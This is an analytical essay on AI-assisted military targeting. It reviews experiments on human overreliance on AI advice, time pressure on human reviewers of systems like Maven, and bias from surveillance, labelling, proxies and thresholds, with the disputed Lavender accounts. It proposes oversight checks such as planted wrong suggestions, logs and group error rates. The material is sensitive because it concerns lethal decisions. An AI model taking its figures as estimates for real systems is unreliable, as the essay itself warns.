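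On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw only the answer and the confidence score, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words the AI based its answer on. That one-point difference could easily be due to chance, and explanations did not clearly improve results on the other tasks either.

For the beer reviews and the law questions, the averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanations helped a little even when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had answered those items correctly, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to ignore the AI.

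Even without an explanation, the confidence score was a good guide to where the AI was wrong. The team had recalibrated it, and the AI got seven of the 25 beer reviews with the lowest scores wrong, but only one of the other 25. Someone who took more care over low scores would have been checking where most of the errors were. The score would not help an operator in this way if the program were usually wrong when it reported 90 per cent confidence.

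The researchers also tried showing a counter-argument whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but they didn't make significantly more correct decisions overall, perhaps because suspecting an error is easier than finding the right answer. Even so, 70 per cent of people judging beer reviews found the AI's help useful when a researcher had picked the highlighted passages, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only a confidence score.

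A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone suggests that these pairs did unusually well. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Explanations from the AI made no clear difference.

### Thinking before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing, such as hiding the workshop's score until the analyst has recorded a first view, does more to reduce overreliance. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal and choose a replacement. A simulated AI gave correct advice three times in four. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main ingredient, such as the rice on a plate of curry, and suggested replacing something else.

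The explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the picture could see that the rice was missing. When the AI was wrong, the results for picking the ingredient to remove were:

| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Picked the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |
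| No AI | – | 49% |

Making people think before they accepted the AI's advice cut overreliance by a quarter, but they still did much worse than people who never saw the advice. The analyst in the workshop example has a similar problem when her screen lists four sources but omits the report that the militia has left. Unlike the people in the study, she has no picture to compare with the list.

The experiment used three kinds of forcing: people had to click to see the advice, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. None did clearly better than the others. Waiting is the easiest to build, but it would take 2 hours and 50 minutes of staff time for 340 suggestions a day, and it leaves no record of what the analyst thought before seeing the score.

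Forcing appears to have made people do worse when the suggestion was right. Over all the questions, they picked the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that success on the right suggestions fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. That drop may be acceptable for target suggestions, because an analyst can return to a depot she wrongly rejected but can't undo a strike on a bakery.

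Analysts may not want the better interface, though. The more people trusted or liked the system, the worse they did when it was wrong, so an army that chooses an interface by asking its staff could easily pick one that misleads them. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which required both the right ingredient and the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work, and they still got only 11 per cent right.

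Asking for an answer first also assumes that the AI hasn't already influenced the analyst's answer. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, a 2023 paper on three experiments, casts some doubt on this assumption. In one experiment, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has spent months with a model that flags garages might call the workshop a depot before she sees any score. An army could test for this by giving the same files to analysts who had never used the software.

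### Making the check cheaper

Explanations can reduce overreliance without any forcing if they save enough effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that earlier explanations had failed because checking them took about as much work as doing the task alone. Their five studies used mazes with four exits and involved 731 people in total. An AI suggested one exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

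The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50-by-50 mazes, people with a highlighted path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the suggestion. This benefit disappeared when the same path was written in words ("left, up, right"), because people had to trace the directions through the maze themselves. In a small follow-up, the software turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance among the 15 people who saw this fell to zero. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

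The written directions closely resemble a language model's paragraph about the workshop, which the analyst has to compare with the records sentence by sentence. The highlighted path worked because it let people check the answer itself. A link that opens the film beside the claim about lorries also lets the analyst check the claim, but an attribution of +1.8 for the database listing only gives her information about the model.

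But every wrong path in the experiment contained a visible mistake. An outdated database entry looks like a current one, so highlighting the entry alone would not reveal the problem. Software can colour a claim whose last observation is four years old, which shows the analyst where an error might be, but she still has to find out whether the building has changed.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2025 review in which Romeo and Conti report that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. They also report that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

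### Experiments with military tasks

People have died in war because operators trusted automated systems too much, and also because they trusted them too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems misidentified aircraft and three people died. The accidents happened partly because crews followed the automated settings by default. Kahn and colleagues cite the opposite error on the USS Vincennes, where the crew disbelieved the ship's computers.

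*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments. In the first, 135 people took part in a simulated drone mission after the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, and a humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

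When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, it would have fallen to about 46 per cent:

0.417 × 72.1 + 0.583 × 27.9 = 46.3

Participants kept some sense of when they had been right. Those who stood by their answers had been 66 per cent confident in them on average, while those who gave in had been 49 per cent confident. Giving in did not make them surer, as their confidence was 48 per cent afterwards. A log of final decisions alone would show these doubtful reversals as ordinary approvals, which is a reason to record confidence as well.

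The participants may have been acting rationally. They didn't know the advice was random, and someone who is 49 per cent sure has good reason to follow an adviser she believes is better. They also had no explanation to examine and couldn't look at the marked image again. In this they were like an analyst who sees a suggestion without its sources or a measured error rate. Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend to model real targeting procedures. In their second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike robot slightly more than the least humanlike one, so a chat assistant for targeting would be better without a friendly personality.

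Horowitz and Kahn used a much larger sample, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then got advice from a supposed human analyst or AI, described either as extensively tested or as still in testing. The advice was right about half the time. People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, they changed their answers in an estimated 20 per cent of rounds if they had the least background in AI, 25 per cent if they had somewhat more, and 16 per cent if they had the most.

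Horowitz and Kahn see this as evidence that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. They may be right, but the rate of changed answers combines cases where the advice was good with cases where it was bad, so the 16 per cent could reflect better judgement or just greater stubbornness. Many participants also had little skill of their own with which to judge the advice. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, and tossing a coin would have given 2.5.

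Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds with advice and the civilians in 23 per cent. In the easier rounds, where the aircraft's features were visible, civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9 per cent of trials. That appears to be a share of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong. If so, the share of wrong advice they followed was perhaps twice as high.

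The study concludes that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggests that their training may explain it, though it can't prove this. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task, and so had less reason to take advice. They got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI became far more familiar in that time.

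The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is usually sensible, but in this experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trained officers may therefore be more easily misled than civilians by the words "extensively tested" on a targeting screen if the system was tested in conditions unlike those of the war, such as in summer for a war fought in snow.

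*Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advisers in military ethical dilemmas, reports more reassuring comments from participants. Several wrote that they didn't trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But few people would say they had followed advice blindly, so Holbrook's result, which is based on what people did, carries more weight on this point.

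### How far volunteers stand in for analysts

No published experiment seems to have had serving targeting analysts review suggestions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations. The experiment with cadets comes closest, but they were students identifying drawings of aircraft.

Real analysts have some advantages over the volunteers and should do better in those respects. They know their imagery, can ask for more of it, and usually have longer than ten seconds. But the experiments may still overstate how well analysts would do. Bansal's participants, like those who tested conformal lists, got feedback after every answer, which a targeting analyst can't count on.

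The volunteers also saw errors often, in 16 to 50 per cent of cases. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst whose software is wrong once in 20 suggestions may therefore be less likely to catch an error than the volunteers were. More accurate software would make fewer errors, but she might miss a larger share of them.

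Incentives also affect overreliance. In the one maze study that varied the reward for correct answers, the larger reward reduced it. Intelligence officers working with Habsora reportedly faced pressure to produce more targets, which encourages them to accept suggestions. An analyst doesn't necessarily have a reason to slow down just because the consequences for people on the ground are serious.

None of the percentages should be used in an estimate for Maven or Habsora. It seems safe to carry over the more general findings that explanations can persuade people of wrong answers, and that they don't do much good unless they make checking easier. The earlier trials of transparency levels fit this fairly well, since their participants could compare the agent's reasons with outside information.

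### Minutes per suggestion

Making suggestions easier to check helps only if operators have time to check them. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who described an artillery targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept", told GZERO Media that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 with them. It now takes in more than 179 data feeds. These figures describe the software's capacity, and it isn't publicly known how many of the targets a person examines. But Manson warns that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check.

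Suppose 50 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift without a break. Together they have 600 hours, or 36,000 minutes:

| Suggestions per day | Minutes each, one reviewer | Minutes each, two separate reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 18 |
| 5,000 | 7.2 | 3.6 |

Reading the 16 items in the workshop's file takes 2 minutes and 40 seconds. At the higher volume, that leaves a single reviewer about four and a half minutes to open the film, listen to the call and look for anything the software missed. With two reviewers, each has less than a minute for this. Even so, each would spend far longer on a file than the 20 seconds reportedly spent on each of Lavender's names, though Kahn and colleagues think that report was likely wrong.

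Higher volume also raises the number of errors that get through. If a fifth of suggestions are wrong, 1,000 suggestions a day include 200 wrong ones, and a team that accepts a tenth of the wrong ones lets through 20. At 5,000 a day, 1,000 are wrong. To let through no more than 20, the same team could accept only one in 50 of them, with a fifth of the time to review each suggestion. No explanation in these experiments brought the acceptance of wrong suggestions close to that rate on a realistic task.

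An army could keep the 36 minutes by employing 250 reviewers instead of 50, but the trend is toward smaller staffs. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 Iraq war. Software can presumably replace much of the clerical work those people did. But some of them may have noticed mistakes while handling the files, and a measure of speed wouldn't capture that. Before the Minab strike, some staff seem to have expected Maven to detect mistakes.

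### Proposals to redesign the review

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An approval can satisfy a rule requiring a human decision even if the human had no time to check whether the suggestion was right.

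*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed, and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements must stay human before they fully integrate these systems, and to use the same technology to improve oversight. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser addresses whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should. Even after a lawful strike, people who live nearby may stop cooperating with the army. Explaining a model's score doesn't help answer whether the force should strike, so a redesign has to leave time for that question.

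To find the time, the 50 reviewers could divide it unequally, spending one minute on each of 4,000 suggestions and 32 minutes on each of the other 1,000, which again comes to 36,000 minutes. For safety, they should only be able to reject a suggestion or put it on hold after the one-minute review, so that nothing goes forward without the longer review. The army would miss some real targets among the 4,000. It would also have to decide who picks the 1,000, because if the software does, the model again controls where people look. A simpler rule would limit the queue to the 1,200 suggestions a day that the staff can review at half an hour each, though commanders who bought the software for its speed will not like either rule.

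Training is a more popular remedy. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train people who use such systems or approve their use, to reduce the risk of automation bias. The West Point results are mildly encouraging, but Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which forcing doctors to think at the moment of diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching them about bias beforehand. An army can do both, but forcing, unlike training, adds time to every review.

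An army could also measure overreliance among its own analysts. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to test whether screeners notice them. A targeting system could plant 100 suggestions known to be wrong among 5,000 real ones, and withdraw each as soon as the reviewer decides, so that it never reaches a strike list. If reviewers accept 30 of the 100, the estimated rate of overreliance is 30 per cent, and the margin of error puts it between roughly 22 and 40 per cent. The planted suggestions would have to include outdated entries and copied reports as well as obvious blunders, or the test would be too easy.

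The same test could show whether a particular explanation is worth showing to reviewers. The army would give it to only half of them, then compare how many planted errors each group accepted and how many confirmed military targets each group rejected. If each group reviewed 100 planted errors, 30 acceptances versus 28 would be little evidence of an effect, while 30 versus 12 would be hard to attribute to chance.

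## How bias enters target generation, and what explanations reveal of it

An army that plants false suggestions in the queue learns how many its reviewers miss, but not whether the software's own mistakes repeatedly affect the same people or districts. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces system bias to inequalities in society that end up in the data, to developers' choices in processing data and designing the software, and to use in conditions nobody planned for. Blanchard and Bruun note that some experts use "bias" neutrally, so that a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London. Governments worry more narrowly about software that performs worse for people of a certain ethnicity, sex or class and exposes them to unfair treatment.

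SIPRI's 2025 follow-up, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, describes two ways bias can hurt people: software can mistake civilians for targets, or it can fail to notice civilians near a real target. At the workshop, the first error would be flagging the bakery, and the second would be leaving the people upstairs out of the estimate of harm. Both publications rest on interviews and earlier research, and the second also draws on invented scenarios that 15 experts discussed in Stockholm. They are useful for identifying where bias can enter, but they don't measure how biased any system in use is.

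### Who is watched

A model can only learn from places that an army has already searched. Suppose the northern and southern districts of a town each contain 20 depots. Drones film the north for 400 hours and the south for 100, and analysts find 16 depots in the north and four in the south. All 20 database entries are correct, but a model that learns from them will rate a northern building as four times as likely to be a depot as a southern one, even though depots are equally common in both districts. Blanchard and Bruun warn that data can accurately record where an army found its targets and still reproduce the army's uneven surveillance.

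A building's source records won't reveal the problem and may hide it, because a northern building has more film, more intercepted calls and more informants, so its file looks stronger and a language model can write a better-supported paragraph about it. A confidence score will also look right if engineers calibrate it against the depots that analysts found. An attribution gives a clue if the model uses the district as an input. The clearest sign is a record of how long the army watched each district, which isn't in the building's file. Analysts found four depots per 100 hours of film in both districts, so the difference in the number found came from the amount of filming.

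People who appear in little surveillance data face a different danger, because software may undercount them. SIPRI gives the example of software that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are present, and so misses people with little access to phones or the internet. If a family of six above the workshop shares one phone, the software may count one resident. The lawyer would see a count based on real data, and would have no reason to doubt it unless the screen showed that it was an estimate from phone activity.

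The population also changes during a war. SIPRI reports that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during a conflict. A detector trained mostly on pictures of people walking may therefore miss more civilians the longer the war lasts, even if nobody changes the software.

### How people labelled past cases

Someone has to label examples before a model can learn what a militant or a depot looks like. *‘Lavender’*, Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 and Local Call, quotes a source who worked with the team that trained the Israeli system. The source said that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and that its training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

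The source said that training on the communication profiles of wrongly labelled people made Lavender more likely to pick out other civilians when the army applied it to the general population. Rescue workers, for example, presumably call one another at odd hours and travel towards places that have just been bombed. A model trained on them as examples of militants will be more likely to flag other people who do the same.

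If the army has labelled rescue workers as operatives, someone who reads the explanation for one marked man will probably not discover it. His phone records may be accurate, the attribution may be right that his calls raised the score, and a language model may write that he communicates like known operatives, which is true given those labels. Calibration won't expose the error either if the engineers use the same labels as the right answers. A display of similar past cases is more likely to reveal it, provided it shows each person's occupation, who labelled him and on what evidence. An analyst could then notice the mislabelling if, for example, three of the five most similar "operatives" were firefighters.

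Training data can also be skewed even when each label is correct. SIPRI points out that the internet has more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones because of skewed media coverage, and that a model trained on such pictures may be more likely to identify black people as threats.

### Features that stand in for something else

Armies usually can't observe directly whether somebody belongs to an armed group, especially one whose members don't wear uniforms. Developers therefore use proxies, which are observable features they expect to correlate with membership. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of prepaid phone cards. Militants may use them to avoid being traced, but migrant workers may use them because they have no bank account or fixed address.

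Such a proxy can produce different errors for different groups, as an invented example shows. A town has 100 militants, 1,000 migrant workers and 8,900 other civilians. Of these, 60 militants, 700 migrant workers and 890 other civilians use prepaid cards. Migrant workers make up 44 per cent of the 1,590 civilians who use cards, but only 10 per cent of all civilians. About 3.6 per cent of card users are militants, so a model that gives each card user that probability of being a militant is well calibrated for the town as a whole. But the probability is too high for the migrant workers, none of whom is a militant in this example, and too low for the other card users, of whom 6.3 per cent are militants.

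Blanchard and Bruun warn that software can reproduce social inequalities even after developers remove sensitive characteristics, such as nationality, because it finds patterns in the remaining data.

Attributions are more useful here than anywhere else. If the screen shows that a prepaid card raised a man's score, an analyst who knows the town can object that half the building sites in the district use them. Source records would only confirm that the card is his. A written reason could easily make things worse by restating "uses a prepaid card" as "takes steps to avoid surveillance".

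But the analyst needs to know the place, and the model must have few enough features for her to read. Abraham describes a book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, that proposes a machine with "hundreds and thousands" of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. A source told Abraham that Palestinians change phones all the time during war, and people whose homes have been destroyed also change address. The book doesn't mention Lavender, which may not use these features. If a thousand such features each add a little to a score, no single attribution will look strange.

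Proxies for buildings have the same weakness. Experts at the Stockholm workshop considered software that looks for temporary command centres by their shape, materials and the movement of people around them, and warned that it might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity. Unlike an arms store, which is military by nature and looks much the same whoever is using it, an ordinary house becomes a command centre only through what people do there. The software therefore has to interpret their behaviour, and customs missing from its training data can mislead it.

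### What counts as a target

A model can accurately identify people who fit the wrong definition of a target. Abraham quotes a source who asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary is an operative, and whether someone who left years ago still is. The IDF procedure allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, and on people who directly take part in hostilities. "Affiliated with Hamas" is a much wider category in a territory where Hamas ran the ministries.

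According to Abraham's sources, the IDF had changed its policy before Lavender became important. In earlier wars, only senior militants could be "human targets", people the army was allowed to kill at home even with civilians nearby. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army extended this to every rank of Hamas's military wing. Officers could check a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of ordinary members, so the army turned to software. Automation may also have influenced policy. The NZ Herald reports an argument that it enabled the army to accept more civilian casualties by making it easy to produce large numbers of targets, including low-level militants.

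An analyst can't tell from an attribution or a list of sources that the definition is too broad, because both are based on that definition. A confidence score doesn't reveal the problem either, since 90 per cent can mean a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the military wing or a 90 per cent chance of some connection with Hamas. The simplest remedy is to print the definition beside the number. A lawyer who read "Likely affiliated with Hamas, including civil employees" would at least stop to question it. Any written reason should use the same words, because replacing "affiliated" with "operative", as a language model might, changes the legal question.

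SIPRI's experts disagreed about how specific such a definition must legally be. Some think very general profiles are hard to reconcile with the duty to assess each person or object, while others say the law leaves armies broad discretion. But SIPRI concludes that a criterion falls outside that discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to systematic errors an army could have foreseen.

### Where the army sets the threshold

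The same model can produce a short or long target list, depending on the score threshold the army sets for acting. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they were under constant pressure to find more targets, and that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough.

Lowering the score threshold for targets does more damage than the list's average accuracy suggests. If 10,000 people score above 80 and 95 per cent of them are militants, the list contains 500 errors. Moving the threshold to 60 might add another 10,000 people, of whom only 70 per cent are militants. The longer list is still 82.5 per cent right, but 3,000 of the added people are civilians. An officer who still relies on the original 95 per cent will badly overestimate how likely the added people are to be militants.

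A calibrated score for each person would expose a lowered threshold, because the newly added names would have lower scores. A screen that shows only "above threshold" would hide the change. The screen should also show when the threshold last changed and its previous value, so that an analyst can see whether a person would have been flagged before the change. Source records and attributions stay the same when the threshold moves, and a written reason might too, unless the designers require it to mention the change.

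### Feedback from earlier decisions

Engineers who retrain a model need to know which of its earlier suggestions were right, but they usually have only a record of which ones people approved. Suppose a model flags 100 garages as depots, and 50 of them are. If hurried analysts approve 90 and engineers enter all 90 as confirmed depots, the next version learns that such garages are depots 90% of the time rather than half the time. It then gives similar garages higher scores, which encourages analysts to approve them. Blanchard and Bruun describe a related loop, in which software that learns from its users adopts the preferences of particular individuals.

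The loop can also affect intelligence collection. More flags in the northern district may lead to more drones being sent there, and the drones will find more depots, which makes the model seem right.

Provenance is the best defence against this. If the label "confirmed depot" traces back to an analyst's approval of the model's own suggestion, and nobody observed the building independently, the label contains no new evidence. The other explanations all become more convincing with each round. The score rises, the attribution for "garage" grows, and a language model can generate the accurate statement that the building resembles 90 confirmed depots.

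### The dispute over Lavender

Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and dealt directly with software that generated human targets. Four of them said Lavender had marked some 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. One officer, B., said this was the peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of an operative.

The officers said the 90 per cent accuracy figure came from a random sample of several hundred names that staff checked by hand. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved automatic use of the lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the machine had chosen someone. The source who mentioned 20 seconds per target said he used that time only to make sure the target was a man. Fortune (2024) reports the officers' explanation that the list was very long and most people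 on it were of little importance, but says it could not verify the claims.

Multiplying 37,000 by 10 per cent gives a poor estimate, 3,700, of how many people the system wrongly marked. If staff checked 300 names and found 30 errors, sampling error alone would give a range of about 7 to 14 per cent. The sample also came from one moment, and the list grew whenever the army lowered the threshold. More importantly, Abraham says the check measured affiliation with Hamas, so a police officer on its payroll might have counted as a correct identification although he was not in the military wing. These last two faults would make the true error rate higher than 10 per cent. The estimate also does not measure deaths, since the army did not attack everyone the software marked.

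Checking that a target is a man can catch only women who were wrongly marked. If 95 of every 100 wrongly marked people are men, the check removes the five women and leaves the 95 men. It doesn't help the officer recognize the errors that Abraham's sources described, such as marking a militant's relative, a man with the same name and nickname as an operative, or someone using a phone that an operative once owned. Because everyone still wrongly marked is a man, the check also concentrates the risk on men.

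The IDF Spokesperson denied to +972 and Local Call that any such kill list existed. In its statement, the IDF describes Lavender as a database, not a list of confirmed operatives. It says that the army regularly updates and verifies the data, and that a person's inclusion can never be enough on its own to identify him as someone the army may target.

This denial contradicts less of the officers' account than it appears to, because they also described a list of rated suspects, not confirmed operatives. The two sides disagree about whether officers could treat an entry on the list as enough to make someone a target. The IDF describes what its procedures allow, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be true, since people under pressure don't always follow strict procedures.

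Part of the officers' account has some independent support. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre described software that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, with staff choosing the threshold. He said that the army first used it in May 2021 and insisted that people make the final decisions, but he did not call it Lavender. The 20-second figure is much less certain because it rests on one unnamed officer's description of his own work. The most reasonable reading is that automatic approval happened, but that nobody outside the army knows on what scale.

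B. defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument is serious, and an army could test it by giving the same files to the software and to officers and comparing their errors, but no such comparison is public. Even if the software made fewer mistakes, its mistakes would be more alike. Grieving officers will misjudge different people, while a model that treats second-hand phones as suspicious will repeat the same error with every innocent person who bought one.

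### Two districts with equally good explanations

A large difference in accuracy between two groups can be invisible in each individual file. In this example, the northern and southern districts each have 10,000 buildings, and a detector finds 90 per cent of the military buildings in each district.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings | 100 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 90 | 90 |
| Civilian buildings | 9,900 | 9,900 |
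| Share of civilian buildings wrongly flagged | 1% | 3% |
| Wrong flags | 99 | 297 |
| All flags | 189 | 387 |
| Share of flags that are right | 48% | 23% |

A family in the south is three times as likely as a family in the north to have its house flagged, perhaps because southern families build walls around their yards and park lorries at home, while northern families do neither. When the analyst opens a southern file, she sees recent film of a real lorry, an accurate attribution for the wall and a paragraph whose sentences all match their sources. A northern file looks just as good. Every explanation can pass every test of faithfulness while the disparity remains.

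An experienced analyst might sense a problem if she handled all 387 southern flags. But if 20 analysts share them, each sees about 19, mixed with flags from other areas.

To find the gap, the army has to check a random sample of flags from each district thoroughly, using evidence that the software did not have. Ten checks per district would probably be too few. The most likely result is about five correct flags in the north and two in the south, but a difference of three or more would occur about a quarter of the time even if the districts were equally accurate. And even with the real gap, the south would have at least as many correct flags as the north about one time in six.

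Fifty checks per district would probably show the gap. The expected result is 24 correct flags in one district and 12 in the other, and two equally accurate districts would produce a difference that large less than 2 per cent of the time. Actual counts will vary by chance, so samples of 50 would reveal the gap, by the usual statistical standard, about seven times in ten. At three hours each, the 100 checks would take 300 hours, about as long as one pass through the old records in the Minab example.

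### Logs that show a pattern

Drawing such a sample requires a record of what the software suggested and what happened next. An entry for the workshop might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Suggestion | Possible militia depot, southern district |
| Model and training data | Version 7, with labels up to March |
| Definition | "Stores or repairs militia equipment" |
| Threshold | 30%, down from 40% on Monday |
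| Decision | Rejected: civilian use, seen in new film |
| Later check | A second team confirmed the bakery |

The log should record the system's version because an update may introduce a fault. If analysts rejected a fifth of the garages suggested in the south under version 6 and half under version 7, engineers can start by checking what changed between the two. The log should also record the reason for each rejection, since "civilian use" suggests that the suggestion was wrong, while "not enough evidence" may not. It also has to keep suggestions that nobody opened, or it will cover only the cases analysts chose to look at.

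Rejections depend on the reviewers as much as on the software. If a team approves every suggestion, its log will show no sign of bias even if the software is biased, so an army still needs the independent checks.

SIPRI's experts wanted operators to know what data a system learned from, how people had labelled it and how the system performed in tests. But companies keep their training data secret, and many military systems now build on general-purpose models that private firms did not train for any particular battlefield. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system whose training data they couldn't inspect, but it is unclear how many governments agree. Some technical experts also consider machine-learning systems too opaque to audit properly. That objection is weaker for error rates, because an army can count wrong flags in two districts without knowing how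 the model works.

### Error rates by group

An army should calculate at least two rates for each group or district. The first is the share of flags that are right, which the analyst can use to judge how far to trust a flag. The second is the share of civilian buildings that the software wrongly flags, which describes the risk to the people living there. The army can calculate both from the log and the samples. If 38 of 50 sampled southern flags prove wrong, about 294 of all 387 are probably wrong, or roughly 3 per cent of the district's civilian buildings.

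A detector can have equal results in two districts on one rate and unequal results on the other. Suppose engineers fix the southern fault, so that the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian buildings in both districts. Suppose also that the militia moves, so that the south now has 300 military buildings. The detector finds 270 of them and wrongly flags 97 other buildings, so 74 per cent of southern flags are right, compared with 48 per cent in the north. Civilian buildings run the same risk of a false flag in both districts, but a flag in the north deserves much more doubt. An army can therefore appear fair or unfair depending on which rate it chooses to publish.

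Grouping by district is easy because every building has an address. Grouping by ethnicity, disability or income requires data that an army may not have, and SIPRI notes that collecting it could mean more surveillance and less privacy for the people in those groups. A register of a town's minorities would also be dangerous if misused. Small groups are harder to test, since a group with only 15 flags can't provide a sample of 50. For some tests, an army could use volunteers. It could film 100 people walking down a street and 100 people using wheelchairs, then compare how many in each group its detector finds.

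### Changing one sensitive feature

Engineers can also take 1,000 real files, change only the recorded sex, age or district in each, and run the model again. If 80 people move above the threshold when their age changes from 60 to 25, the model relies on age, and someone has to justify that reliance or remove it. This counterfactual test covers many cases at once and doesn't require knowing who was really a militant. SIPRI suggests building checks across demographic groups into weapons reviews, the legal examinations states carry out before adopting new weapons.

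A model can pass this test and still be biased. If the detector in the two-district example never receives the name of the district, changing the name won't affect its output, even though the south still has three times as many false flags. The difference comes from the walls and lorries. Engineers would have to change those in the test as well, and they can only do so if somebody has told them that southern families live this way.

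Changing some features but not others related to them can also produce an unrealistic profile. A file on a 25-year-old man may become one on an 80-year-old woman with the same job, gym and football team, and the model's output for her means little. Changing related features together is more realistic but takes more judgement.

### Blind review of random cases

In a blind review, people judge a file without knowing its score or whether the software flagged it. The files should be a random mixture of flagged and unflagged buildings, so that reviewers can't infer from a file's inclusion that the building was flagged.

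Unflagged cases can also reveal military buildings the software missed, but a random sample is unlikely to include any. In the north, ten of the 9,811 unflagged buildings are military, so a sample of 50 has only about a 5 per cent chance of including at least one. An army would do better to take extra cases from just below the threshold and to collect buildings that other units identified as military without the software's help. Missed civilians are easier to study, because reviewers can count the people living in 50 random buildings and compare the counts with the software's estimates.

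Reviewers who share the software's assumptions are a bigger problem. In the southern sample, 12 of the 50 flags are right. If the reviewers also believe that walls and lorries mean a militia, they may wrongly confirm half of the 38 civilian buildings. They would then report 31 correct flags, or 62 per cent, and the software would look more accurate in the south than in the north. More checks wouldn't help, because all the reviewers would make the same mistake.

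SIPRI recommends diverse development teams and advisers with specific knowledge of the place and its culture. For blind review, at least one reviewer should know how people in the district live and have the authority to overrule the others on that point. The army may struggle to recruit such people in a territory it is bombing. SIPRI also recommends training operators to detect bias, but leaves open whether this would overburden them. With 340 suggestions a day, it probably would, and even trained operators can't see the pattern from their desks.

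A strike makes it harder to establish whether a building was in military use. Rubble may hide what was inside, and the army may control neither the site nor access to witnesses. A series of explosions from stored ammunition is clear evidence, but the absence of weapons in the ruins is not, since the militia could have moved them the day before. Databases should therefore have an entry for "unknown". If staff record every destroyed building as military unless someone proves otherwise, each unresolved case will lower the recorded error rate. Most checks should take place before any strike, while the building can still be examined.

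### What armed forces are known to do

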